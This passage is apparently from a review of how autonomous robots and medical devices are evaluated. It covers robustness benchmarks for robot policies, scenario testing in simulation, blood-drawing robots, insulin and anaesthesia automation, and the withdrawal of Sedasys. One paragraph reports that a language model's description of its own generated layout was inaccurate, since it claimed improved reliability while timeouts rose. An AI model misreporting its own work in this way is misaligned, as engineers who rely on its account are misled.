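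Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven policies on 40 tasks, with five random starts per task. They applied 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths, for a total of 13,200 altered attempts and 200 standard ones per policy, or 93,800 attempts in all. They matched each altered attempt with a standard attempt at the same task from the same random start. Success rates fell from 79–97% under standard conditions to 40–63% with the changes.

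Standard scores poorly predicted how much a policy's success rate would fall when attempts were altered. Two policies succeeded in 95% of standard attempts, but one fell to 57% in altered attempts and the other to 50%. To compare policies with different standard scores, Chen and colleagues divide the altered success rate by the standard rate to get the share of success a policy keeps. The first policy keeps 60%.

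Covering part of the image reduced success the most, leaving policies with 33% of their normal success on average. They kept 39% when the gripper's reported position was slightly wrong, 48% when commands to the arm arrived late, and 78% when an irrelevant object was added to the scene. Of these conditions, a partly covered image is probably the closest to blood or smoke in front of a surgical camera.

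The strength of a disturbance can matter as much as its kind. The policy π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate when the camera image had slight motion blur, 36% with medium blur, and 0.5% with strong blur. Another policy kept about 68% at all three strengths. Averaging the three results would hide the level of blur at which π0.5 stops working, which a developer needs to know to decide when the robot should stop.

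### Memorised movements

Zhou and colleagues found more direct evidence that policies memorise. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, a policy still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the policy picked up the soup. It also made almost the same movements when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

These policies failed badly when objects were in new positions. After Zhou and colleagues changed the positions, OpenVLA and π0 failed all 50 attempts at each task in one set, while the newer π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts. Fei and colleagues similarly found that several policies coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object was somewhere else.

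A policy can therefore score well on reworded instructions without following them. OpenVLA-OFT lost little when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, but on one set of tasks its success rate also hardly changed when they deleted the instruction altogether. When they told it to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because it tended to carry out the original task. Instructions can still affect such policies, though. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA kept two-thirds of its normal success with some rewordings but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting text. The result of a rewording test evidently depends a lot on who writes the new wording.

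Some policies withstood changes in lighting because they use a second camera on the robot's wrist, where the view changes less. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. The success rate of OpenVLA, which has only the main camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% when the lighting changed. SRT-H's wrist cameras might give it a similar advantage.

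Real situations usually differ from training in more than one way. A robot in an unfamiliar home meets new furniture, new lighting and new objects all at once. If the effects of two changes were independent, a camera change that alone leaves 60% of normal success and a new starting pose that alone leaves 50% would together leave 30%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials each, and success was consistently lower than it would be if the effects were independent. Testing one change at a time therefore likely overstates how well prepared a policy is for a new place.

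### Whether more varied training helps

Varied training reduces the loss in performance, but more for some changes than for others. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful attempts in varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with altered camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses. The team generated the training scenes with the same software as the test scenes. The gains therefore show that a policy can learn to handle the kinds of change its developers included in training, but they are little evidence of how it would handle other kinds.

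Newer policies also seem to lose less performance when tasks are varied. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of 2,000 standard LIBERO attempts and 80.0% of Fei and colleagues' 10,030 variants, without extra training for the variants. The best public policy that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025 succeeded in 69.6%. But ABot-M0 still failed about six times as often on the variants as on the standard tasks.

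Physical Intelligence, which developed π0, trained π0.5 on more varied data. Of the seven policies Chen and colleagues tested, π0.5 had the highest success rate both with and without changes, but the changes reduced it from 97% to 63%. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe the company's newer model of that name as a generalist model with "emergent capabilities". Chen and colleagues did not test π0.7, so their results may understate what the company's latest policy can do.

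These LIBERO results all come from simulation. The most careful test on hardware comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), in which a Toyota Research Institute (TRI) team evaluated its own policies. The team trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then trained it further on each task of interest. It compared the result with a policy trained from scratch on that task alone.

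Developers testing their own robots can unintentionally favour a policy, for instance by placing an object where it is easier to grasp. To guard against this, the TRI team randomised the order of the policies and hid from the person running each trial which one was in control. Before each attempt, the operator laid a picture of the intended starting scene over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Other people rechecked about 27% of the trials and disagreed with the recorded outcome in 2.3% of those.

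The study included 50 hardware trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, 1,800 in total, and usually 200 simulated trials per combination. On simulated tasks from the original training, the broadly trained policy was clearly better than the single-task policy on 3 of 16 tasks under standard conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. On hardware, it was clearly better in 2 of 3 comparisons under standard conditions and 2 of 5 under changed conditions. Broad training therefore seems to help most when conditions change, but the evidence comes mainly from simulation. With only 50 attempts per policy, a test will usually miss a difference smaller than about 28 percentage points, so the hardware trials could easily have missed a real advantage.

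Changed conditions still lowered success on most tasks, even for the broadly trained policy. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, that policy succeeded in only 33.5% of attempts, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting position. The team deliberately made the tasks hard enough for policies to succeed about half the time, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to have flattered the results. It also means that the success rates don't indicate how reliable such a robot would be at ordinary work.

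Broad training also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task. When setting a breakfast table, the broadly trained policy did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. This could be useful in surgery, where demonstrations of rare cases are hard to collect. Researchers disagree about whether enough data would close the remaining gap.

### Searching for failures

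The LIBERO tests apply a fixed list of changes. Developers of automated vehicles make heavy use of scenario-based testing, in which testers also search for the combinations of conditions that make a robot fail and try to estimate how often it would fail in use.

The engineers start with a general description, such as "a robot drives to a goal past obstacles". They turn it into variables, such as the map, the number of obstacles and the amount of sensor noise, and give each one a range. Software then picks a value for every variable and checks that the resulting scene is possible. If obstacles completely block the route, for example, the engineers learn nothing useful about the robot when it fails to arrive.

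In *ROBOVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) stress-tested a simulated small wheeled robot navigating indoors. They used five maps, one based on a real university building, and created 5,480 scenarios by varying the routes, obstacles, sensor faults and software settings. They ran each scenario 20 times, simulating about 1,800 hours of driving in about seven hours on a large computer cluster.

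Running each scenario 20 times separates two kinds of failure. If the robot fails every time, it cannot handle something about the scenario, but if it fails only twice, the failures are partly due to chance, such as random sensor noise.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Success rate | Share of failures from scenarios that failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Straying too far from the planned path | 98.1% | 35% |
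| Robustness | Accumulating over 0.3 m of error in its estimate of its own position | 82.8% | 33% |
| Safety | Coming too close to an obstacle | 61.2% | 94% |

Most of the safety failures happened when there were many obstacles or when one suddenly appeared in front of the robot. Because these failures are consistent, engineers can fix the software for those conditions or exclude the conditions from the operational design domain. The robustness failures are harder to deal with because most came from scenarios in which the robot sometimes succeeded. Across the tests, failures clustered at corners, doorways and walls and were rare in straight corridors, so a team that tested on one open map would have missed many of them.

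The 61.2% depends on a strict definition of unsafe. Pasch and colleagues treated each square obstacle as a circle reaching to its corners and added a margin for stopping, so a robot that passed 20 cm from the flat side of a box 0.8 m wide would count as unsafe. However, the rates look better because they leave out runs in which the robot failed to start. Pasch and colleagues didn't consider these to be navigation failures, but a hospital that bought such a robot would care about them too. The three tests add up to about 90,000 analysed runs, although 5,480 scenarios with 20 runs each make 109,600.

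Twenty runs per scenario are also too few to reveal rare failures, since a robot that fails 1% of the time would probably complete all 20.

### From failures found to failures expected

The failure rate in such a test isn't the rate to expect in use, because testers deliberately include many difficult scenarios. To estimate the expected rate P, engineers multiply the failure rate f in each type of situation by the share w of real use that it makes up, and add the results:

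P = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The invented numbers below are for a robot that delivers supplies in a hospital.

| Situation | Share of real trips | Failure rate in simulation | Contribution to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 95% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| Fixed obstacle | 4% | 5% | 0.20% |
| Person steps out suddenly | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

The expected failure rate is about 0.8%, whereas a test that gave each situation equal time would give 18%. If people actually step out on 2% of trips, the expected rate rises to about 1.3%. The simulator can't show how often people step out, so someone has to count in real corridors. For gallbladder surgery, Wong and colleagues' difficulty grades could give a rough estimate of how often each situation occurs, but the frequency of very rare anatomy is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

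Hodge and colleagues had language models look for scenarios that a robot would find difficult, because random sampling mostly produces ones it handles easily. Their simulated robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model received descriptions of the robot, its surroundings and the safety requirements, and wrote a layout. A second model criticised the layout, and the first revised it. If the layout caused trouble in the simulator, the program made variations on it. Otherwise, it tried something new.

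The team compared this method with two kinds of random placement, using 512 layouts per method and 50 attempts per layout. The robot succeeded in about 80% of attempts on the random layouts but less often on the language model's layouts, which also led to more collisions. It repeatedly had trouble with dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point. When boxed in, it either kept trying to get out until time ran out or pushed an obstacle aside.

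The search tried a narrower range of layouts than random placement did. The language model usually chose 20 tiles and 10 obstacles, the most the rules allowed, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. It often arranged the obstacles in circles, lines and similar patterns. Some of the search's advantage may therefore come from crowding the room rather than from clever layouts. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the search alongside random placement, which seems right, since a search that concentrates on one weakness can overlook others.

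The language model's descriptions of its own layouts could not always be trusted. According to one description, a revised layout had fewer obstacles near the start to improve reliability. Collisions fell from 144 to 89 over 50 attempts, but the number of attempts that timed out rose from 2 to 15. Engineers would have to check such descriptions against the measurements before using them in a safety case.

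The last step is to repeat scenarios on a physical robot. Engineers have to repeat the failures, to find which were faults of the simulator, and a sample of the successes, to find scenarios that the robot passes in simulation but fails in reality. Neither Pasch and colleagues nor Hodge and colleagues took this step, though Hodge and colleagues plan to. Physical tests can expose problems that simulation does not, as they did for the robot arm for space debris that Farrell and colleagues describe.

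### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator can produce only the physics and events that its programmers included. Hodge and colleagues' search could cover thousands of arrangements of fixed obstacles, but however long it ran, it could not show whether the robot fails on a wet floor or when a person walks past, because the simulated room had neither.

Soft tissue is especially hard to simulate. A bowl keeps its shape when a gripper lifts it, so a simulator needs little more than its shape, weight and friction. A gallbladder stretches, folds, slips and tears, and the force that tears it depends on how inflamed it is. Scar tissue may hold firmly in one place and give way a few millimetres away. If the simulated scar always separates before the duct does, a robot that pulls too hard could complete a million simulated operations without injuring a duct, then tear one in its first real patient.

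Bleeding is also hard to simulate. A realistic simulator would have to model how fast blood leaves the vessel, where it pools, how it covers the anatomy and smears the lens, and how all of this changes when the robot applies suction or pressure. Errors would build up, because a slightly wrong image leads the robot to move differently, which changes the bleeding again.

Engineers can partly compensate by varying the simulated physics at random, so the policy must cope with both weak and strong tissue. This helps when they know what varies but not by how much, though it can't account for anything they left out of the simulation.

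Simulation is still useful for finding faults. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even crude simulators exposed bugs in a robot's navigation software. A failure in simulation gives engineers something specific to investigate, even if the physics is rough, but a success is weaker evidence because the simulator may leave out conditions that would make the real robot fail.

### How well simulated and real results agree

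Defenders of simulation reply that engineers can check a simulator against hardware by running the same policy from the same starting positions in both and comparing the success rates. If the rates agree over a wide range of conditions, engineers have some reason to trust the simulator's results in similar conditions that they haven't tried on hardware.

The TRI team compared policies in simulation and on real robots, and the agreement was mixed. On two of the three tasks it compared under standard conditions, every policy did better on the real robot, although the team had expected the opposite because simulation involves less uncertainty. A time limit probably caused the difference on one of these tasks, turning a mug the right way up. The simulator stopped slow attempts that a human operator would have allowed to finish, and when the team applied the same limit to the real attempts, their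 success rate was similarly low. The team had not found the cause for the other task, putting a kiwi in the centre of the table.

Simulation was somewhat better at indicating which policy was best. With all tasks combined, the broadly trained policy with further training on each task beat the single-task policy both in simulation and on hardware. Without that further training, it roughly matched the single-task policy in simulation but did worse on the real robot under standard conditions. The team also changed the conditions differently in simulation and on hardware, so it couldn't compare those results directly. The study therefore doesn't check how well simulation predicts the drop in performance under changed conditions, which the LIBERO tests measure.

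A simulator doesn't have to be perfect to save physical trials. Suppose engineers pair each physical trial with a simulated one from the same starting position, and let r be the correlation between the two results. If simulated runs are so cheap that the simulated success rate is known almost exactly, engineers can use it to correct the physical estimate for luck in the choice of starting positions. The number of physical trials needed for a given precision then falls to a fraction

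1 − r²

of the original number. A measurement that would take 400 physical trials alone takes 76 if r is 0.9, but 300 if r is 0.5. A mediocre simulator therefore saves only a quarter of the work.

The correlation also has to hold for the failures that matter. Engineers might confirm on dead tissue that a simulator predicts very well whether a robot can place a clip on a clean duct, but this would not show whether the simulator is accurate for a bleeding artery. They would need physical trials with real or imitated bleeding to check that, and scarred tissue to check its predictions for scarring.

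## Autonomous medical devices in patients

Some machines already act on patients without a person controlling each movement or dose. They draw blood, reshape corneas, mill bone and adjust the flow of insulin or anaesthetic. They provide better evidence of how well a robot will treat living people than simulations and experiments on dead tissue, which can't show this. Each machine is used for only some patients or only part of the job, and people do the rest.

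### Counting the patients a machine turns away

Suppose 100 patients arrive and 70 of them meet a machine's entry conditions. If the machine succeeds with 95% of those 70, it has handled 66.5% of the patients who arrived:

0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665

The manufacturer can truthfully report a success rate of 95%, which is the figure an eligible patient wants. A hospital working out how many staff it still needs should use 66.5%, because staff have to treat everyone else. The second figure is lower because it divides the same number of successes by all patients, not just the eligible ones.

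*Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot and its assessment*, by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2023), describes a year of blood draws by a robot called MagicNurse at a Shanghai hospital. The robot found veins with visible and near-infrared light. Of the 6,255 patients who agreed to let it draw their blood, it succeeded with 5,628.

| Who counts in the denominator | Patients | Success rate |
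|---|---|---|
| Patients the robot punctured | 5,966 | 94.3% |
| Also the 50 patients the robot refused | 6,016 | 93.6% |
| Also the 164 patients with tattoos or scars in the way | 6,180 | 91.1% |
| Also the 75 patients who changed their minds | 6,255 | 90.0% |

The published figure is 94.3%. Even the last row leaves out everyone who never agreed to try the robot.

In the same study, the robot and nurses both drew blood from 154 volunteers. The robot took 205 seconds on average, compared with 52 for the nurses. But the nurses underfilled 60 of their 616 tubes, while the robot underfilled none, and 90 volunteers found the nurse's needle more painful, compared with 17 for the robot's. The paper lists the robot's manufacturer among its authors' affiliations.

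An earlier robot did much worse when veins were hard to reach. Rutgers' *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device* reports a success rate of 87% for all 31 participants and 97% for the 25 whose veins were easy to reach, so the robot must have failed about half the time with the other six.

### A robot that draws blood without an operator

On 19 August 2026, the FDA authorised Aletta, a blood-drawing robot from the Dutch company Vitestro, for adults in outpatient settings. A supervisor trained in drawing blood can oversee up to three machines at once.

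The patient puts an arm in the machine and presses a button. Near-infrared light shows the machine where to start looking, and ultrasound then measures the depth, width and direction of the veins. Doppler ultrasound, which detects the direction of blood flow, distinguishes a vein from an artery. Only if the machine finds a suitable vein does it apply a tourniquet, insert the needle, fill the tubes and put on a bandage. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops.

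epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) summarises the main published trial, which took place in three Dutch outpatient departments in 2025. The machine examined 1,743 patients and found no suitable vein in 110 of them (6%). It tried the other 1,633 and succeeded at the first attempt with 94.5%. Counting the patients it turned away, it succeeded with 88.5%.

In published studies, trained American phlebotomists, the staff who draw blood, succeed at the first attempt in 93 to 97% of patients. Whether Aletta matches them depends on which patients are counted. The FDA says the machine is comparable to people or better "when it proceeds with a stick". The 94.5% figure supports that claim, but phlebotomists also try many of the patients that Aletta would turn away. Similarly, Aletta's 92.7% success rate in patients who described their own veins as difficult is not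 directly comparable with the usual 75 to 85% for phlebotomists, because it includes only patients in whom the machine had already found a good vein.

A fairer comparison would include the phlebotomist who takes over. Suppose phlebotomists succeed at the first attempt with 80% of the 110 patients Aletta turned away. Adding those 88 patients to Aletta's 1,543 successes gives 1,631 out of 1,743, or 93.6%. On that assumption, a department using both would do about as well as one with phlebotomists alone, though near the bottom of their range of success rates.

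Someone would still have to draw blood from the 110 patients and try again with the 90 or so on whom the machine failed, about one patient in nine. Three machines handling 12 patients an hour each would leave about four an hour for a person. The nearest person would often be the supervisor, who is meant to be watching the machines.

A machine can improve its success rate by turning more patients away. Suppose Aletta had refused another 100 patients, 70 of whom it would have succeeded with. Its success rate among patients it tried would rise from 94.5% to 96.1%, but its success rate among all patients, including those it refused, would fall from 88.5% to 84.5%. Refusing them might still be right, since it would spare 30 people a failed needle insertion. But a buyer who saw only the 96.1% would think the machine had become more useful.

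Vitestro's *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023), the registration for its trial programme, excluded pregnant women and people who couldn't follow instructions. It also excluded any arm with a tattoo, swelling, bruising or extensive scarring at the elbow, or with a surgically joined artery and vein of the kind that dialysis patients have. To its credit, the company registered the share of participants punctured as an outcome in advance, so any omission of that figure from the results would be noticeable.

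Patients may also prefer to have a person draw their blood. Luuk Giesen, who led the trial and is Vitestro's chief medical officer, says in Clinical Chemistry's *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026) that patients should always have the choice. After trying the machine, 18% said they would rather have a person next time. If a person drew blood from all of them, and their veins were like everyone else's, Aletta would handle about 73% of patients.

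Vitestro paid for the trial, which had no comparison group of patients whose blood was drawn by phlebotomists. Side effects occurred in 0.6% of draws, and all were mild. With no serious injuries in 1,633 draws, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 1 in 540. Phlebotomists probably cause serious injuries much less often than that, so the trial can't show whether Aletta or a phlebotomist is safer. The FDA also reviewed clinical data that Vitestro had not published by August 2026. Its announcement doesn't establish how Aletta would perform with children, with hospital inpatients or in emergencies, as Patient Care Online (2026) points out.

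### Machines that cut to a plan

In laser eye surgery, the surgeon chooses the correction and fixes the eye in position. Gumbs and colleagues describe how one laser then cuts a flap in the cornea and another removes tissue underneath, both in a programmed sequence. A camera tracks the eye, and the laser pauses if the eye moves too far. Surgeons do most of the patient selection beforehand, when they measure the cornea and turn away patients whose corneas are too thin or irregular.

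The PROWL studies, which the FDA ran with the US Navy and the National Eye Institute, followed 574 patients through LASIK surgery. More than 95% were satisfied with their vision afterwards. But among those who had no visual symptoms before surgery, such as halos or glare, up to 46% had at least one three months later. Less than 1% had great difficulty with their usual activities because of these symptoms. The laser may have removed exactly the intended tissue in these patients, so its precision is a poor guide to how well they see at night. Surgeons can't do anything closely equivalent by hand, and patients mostly choose between the laser and glasses or contact lenses.

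Robotic bone milling does a job that surgeons also do by hand. In a hip replacement, the surgeon hollows out the thigh bone to hold the stem of the artificial joint. With a milling robot, the surgeon plans the cavity on a scan, clamps the bone in place and matches the scan to it. The robot then cuts the cavity while the surgeon watches, ready to stop it.

Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of a Primary Total Hip Replacement*, tested an early robot of this kind, ROBODOC, on 74 patients and compared them with 80 whose surgeons worked by hand. In 13 of the 74 operations (18%), the system failed and the surgeon had to finish manually. When the robot finished the operation, patients had more equal leg lengths and a better-aligned implant. But 11 of those 61 patients later dislocated the hip, compared with 3 of the 80 treated by hand.

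Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a bad limp, and in all eight the surgeon found a torn tendon in a muscle that steadies the hip. Making room for the robot probably damaged the muscle. If so, the robot followed its plan for the bone well, but the plan didn't cover the surrounding soft tissue. The trial is more than 20 years old, and newer robots and techniques may avoid this damage. Lee and colleagues list TSolution One, a successor to ROBODOC, among the most autonomous surgical robots that the FDA had cleared by 2023.

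### Machines that adjust a drug

Automated insulin delivery has been tested outside hospitals for months, which is unusual for an autonomous medical device. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin and must take it to keep their blood sugar from rising. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures sugar every few minutes, and a program adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Most systems still need users to enter their meals, because insulin takes time to work and the program would otherwise react too late.

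In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) gave 112 patients an automated insulin system and 56 a pump and sensor that they managed themselves. In the automated group, the share of time with blood sugar in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, a gain of more than two hours a day. It stayed at 59% in the other group. The automation ran for a median of 90% of the time, so the typical user was without it for over two hours a day. One patient in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, after the tube delivering the insulin failed, a fault the program couldn't correct by changing the dose.

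*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a far more common form of the disease. All 319 patients already used insulin. Over 13 weeks, the automated group went from 48% of the time in range to 64%, while patients who kept their usual insulin routine went from 51% to 52%. These results are good, but the comparison is with patients managing their own disease, since no clinician could adjust someone's insulin every few minutes all day. Even the better systems left patients outside the range about a third of the time.

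Closed-loop anaesthesia works in a similar way, but with an anaesthetist in the room. Electrodes on the forehead record brain activity, and a monitor turns the signal into a number that indicates how deeply unconscious the patient is. The anaesthetist picks a target, and a program raises or lowers the drug dose to stay near it. Eichhorn (2026) notes in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* that keeping a patient at the right depth by hand is difficult.

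Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* summarises a meta-analysis by Felippe, Dias and colleagues that combined trials of systems that automate anaesthesia. According to the article, automation increased the time patients spent at the right depth of anaesthesia by 17.6% and cut the time they spent too deep by 17.2%. It didn't increase the risk of anaesthesia that was too light, and doctors could remove patients' breathing tubes sooner.

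Such a comparison favours the program, because it only has to keep one number near a target, and the main results measure how well it did that. An anaesthetist also watches for bleeding, allergic reactions and a blocked airway, and may let the number drift while dealing with something more urgent. The earlier removal of breathing tubes is better evidence of a benefit to patients. Neither result shows that the program could work without the anaesthetist.

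### Sedasys

Ethicon, an American company owned by Johnson & Johnson, made a machine called Sedasys to sedate patients without an anaesthetist in the room. It gave them propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel or stomach with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor's own team ran the machine.

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes a machine that sedated patients with propofol while monitoring their blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It checked how awake they were by asking them to squeeze a handset. When oxygen saturation fell to 92%, it suspended the drug and later resumed at a lower rate. If a patient stopped breathing or ran dangerously low on oxygen, it stopped the propofol until a clinician restarted it. When blood pressure was low, it sounded an alarm but left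 the doctor to decide whether to change the dose, because the cause might be a fainting reflex and cutting the drug might be the wrong response.

The machine's main safety response was therefore to stop the drug. But propofol takes some minutes to wear off, and a patient who isn't breathing may need someone to open the airway and push air into the lungs at once. Sedasys could raise the oxygen supply but couldn't do either.

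Johnson & Johnson had evidence that the machine was safe for the patients it was meant for. In *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013), the company reported that patients had fewer and milder falls in oxygen than a control group, and that 99% recovered within 10 minutes. Daniel Pambianco, a paid consultant to the company, led the main trial of 1,000 patients. The control group received older sedatives from the endoscopy team, so the trial didn't compare the machine with an anaesthetist giving propofol, the service it was supposed to make unnecessary.

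The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010 over safety, then approved it in May 2013 only for adults who were healthy or had mild disease, and only for the two procedures. The approval excluded pregnant women and patients with a full stomach or an allergy to eggs or soya, and it required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available. According to Innolitics' *SEDASYS COMPUTER-ASSISTED PERSONALIZED SEDATION SYSTEM*, which reproduces the FDA's record, the agency wanted studies in ordinary practice partly to decide whether it could drop that last requirement.

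The company launched Sedasys in October 2014 and abandoned it in March 2016. It said that it wanted to concentrate on products with more growth. Gapinski (2016) interviewed doctors and hospitals and found several other explanations:

- **Billing.** An insurer typically paid one fee for the procedure, and an anaesthetist billed separately. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthetist, but the clinic paid for Sedasys out of its own fee while the insurer kept the saving.
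- **Narrow range.** Carl Noback, an anaesthesia doctor, said that few patients were in the healthiest grade and that most colonoscopy patients had mild or severe disease. The severe cases were outside the permitted range.
- **The anaesthetist nearby.** Clinics were unsure whether "immediately available" meant in the room or in the building. Some had wanted the machine so that they wouldn't need an anaesthetist at all.
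- **Liability and restructuring.** Some clinics may have feared lawsuits, and Johnson & Johnson was cutting jobs in its device business.

To see how the first three combined, suppose a clinic sees 100 patients, 60 of whom are eligible for Sedasys. Replacing the anaesthetist for those 60 saves insurers at least $36,000 but costs the clinic $9,000 to $12,000, on top of a machine priced at up to $200,000. An anaesthetist must still sedate many of the other 40 and stay close by for the 60. If the clinic has to pay for one anyway, using the machine makes little sense.

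Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital that used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures, found that it improved efficiency and patient satisfaction. The hospital said the company had described the decision as purely economic. Loma Linda, a hospital in California, had a worse experience because the machine took longer to set up and added to the cost of each case. Its doctors came to use it only for patients who were hard to sedate in other ways. *Case study*, by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, attributes the failure to a lack of demand, citing the limited range of procedures and opposition from the anaesthetists' professional society.

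Ethicon denied that safety played any part in its decision to withdraw Sedasys. That may be true, but the device had been recalled. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in a database run by investigative journalists, lists a recall that began in May 2015 in Class 1, the FDA's most serious category. The FDA closed the recall in May 2016, after Ethicon had decided to withdraw. The economic explanation has the most support, and the FDA's limits were part of it because they reduced how much work the machine could save. Sedasys was on sale for 17 months, which gave its makers little time to show that the limits could safely be relaxed.

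### What adverse-event reports add

Trials of a few hundred or a few thousand patients miss rare harms. The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. These included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into patients in about 15% of the reports, and instruments gave off electrical sparks in about 11%. In 7%, the surgeons stopped using the robot and finished the operation another way. From 2007 onwards, the rate of reported deaths and injuries stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations.

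Nearly all these reports concern machines that a surgeon controls throughout. They provide useful evidence about broken instruments, frozen screens and faulty insulation, which could also affect an autonomous robot, but almost none about what happens when a robot itself decides where to cut.

The reports are also a poor basis for estimating risk. Hospitals don't report every injury, and nobody knows what share they leave out. If they reported one injury in ten, 1,391 reports would represent nearly 14,000 injuries. If press coverage prompted them to report one in five, reports would double without the robots becoming more dangerous. A report isn't proof that the device caused the harm either, since a very sick patient might have died in any operation.

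MAUDE also doesn't record how often hospitals use a device without trouble, so its reports alone can't give a rate of problems. Fifty reports would be alarming for a robot used 1,000 times but reassuring for one used a million times. Alemzadeh and colleagues had to get the number of operations, about 1.75 million, from elsewhere.

The same difficulties affect newer reports about AI. In February 2026, Reuters investigated TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. It shows surgeons where their instruments are, but the surgeons still hold them. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the manufacturer added AI in 2021. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more, and at least 10 patients had been injured, two of them reportedly with strokes after damage to an artery. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had shown an instrument in the wrong place.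 The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The increase is worrying, but surgeons may also have used the system more often after 2021, or become more willing to report problems.

Recalls provide somewhat firmer evidence, because a manufacturer or regulator must have identified a fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices had been recalled, some more than once, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most AI-enabled devices analyse images or signals and never touch a patient, so these figures can't be applied directly to robots. But they suggest that serious faults are often found soon after release, when relatively few patients have used a device.

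A useful record for an autonomous robot would show how many operations it did and whether the robot or the surgeon was in control when something went wrong. It would also include every time the robot stopped or rejected a case, even if nobody was hurt. Hospitals could collect most of this automatically from the robot's logs.

### What these machines have in common

The successful machines work under similar conditions. People make the difficult decisions beforehand and screen out unsuitable patients. The relevant part of the body either stays still or is easy to track, and the machine controls only a few things. If the machine stops, someone can usually take over without much harm. Gallbladder removal meets few of these conditions.

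| Task | What people decide beforehand | What the machine must follow | If the machine stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser eye surgery | The correction and the patient's suitability | The position of the eye | The surgeon can usually resume |
| Bone milling | The shape of the cavity | A clamped bone | The surgeon finishes by hand |
| Insulin delivery | The patient's settings, and meals as they come | One sugar reading | The patient takes over |
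| Closed-loop anaesthesia | The target depth | One number from the brain signal | The anaesthetist is in the room |
| Drawing blood | The tubes needed and the arm's suitability | One vein | A phlebotomist tries instead |
| Removing a gallbladder | The general approach | Ducts and arteries that fat may hide | A cut artery keeps bleeding |

Robots can cut some soft tissue autonomously. AquaBeam, a water-jet robot for enlarged prostates, automatically cuts along an outline that the surgeon marks on an ultrasound image. In *WATER*, Gilling, Barber and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 181 men to the robot or to the standard operation, in which a surgeon cuts with an electrified loop. After six months, symptoms had improved by about the same amount in both groups. Complications affected 26% of men in the robot group and 42% in the standard group, and cutting took 4 minutes with the robot and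 27 with the loop.

This is strong evidence that a robot can match surgeons on a soft-tissue task. But the trial accepted only patients with prostates of 30 to 80 ml, and the surgeon marked the areas to avoid. The prostate stays roughly in place during the few minutes of cutting, so the plan remains valid. The robot doesn't have to find a duct or separate one structure from another, and the surgeon controls any bleeding afterwards.

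In gallbladder surgery, dissection changes what the surgeon can see and where structures lie, so a plan made from a scan soon becomes out of date. Patient selection is also harder. Aletta can examine an arm with ultrasound and rule the patient out before inserting a needle, whereas surgeons often discover how scarred a gallbladder is only once the patient is under anaesthetic. Clipping and cutting the duct and artery after the surgeon has exposed them is closer to the conditions in the table, because the surgeon has already identified the anatomy, though the tissue still moves and an artery can still bleed.

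Researchers hope that learned policies will let robots work without these conditions, by reacting to what they see instead of following a plan. There is little clinical evidence on whether they will. Lee and colleagues found only two FDA-cleared surgical robots whose official records mentioned machine learning, and it helped with aligning images, moving the camera and measuring distances, not with cutting. Aletta uses AI to find veins, but then aims for the middle of a vein it has already measured.

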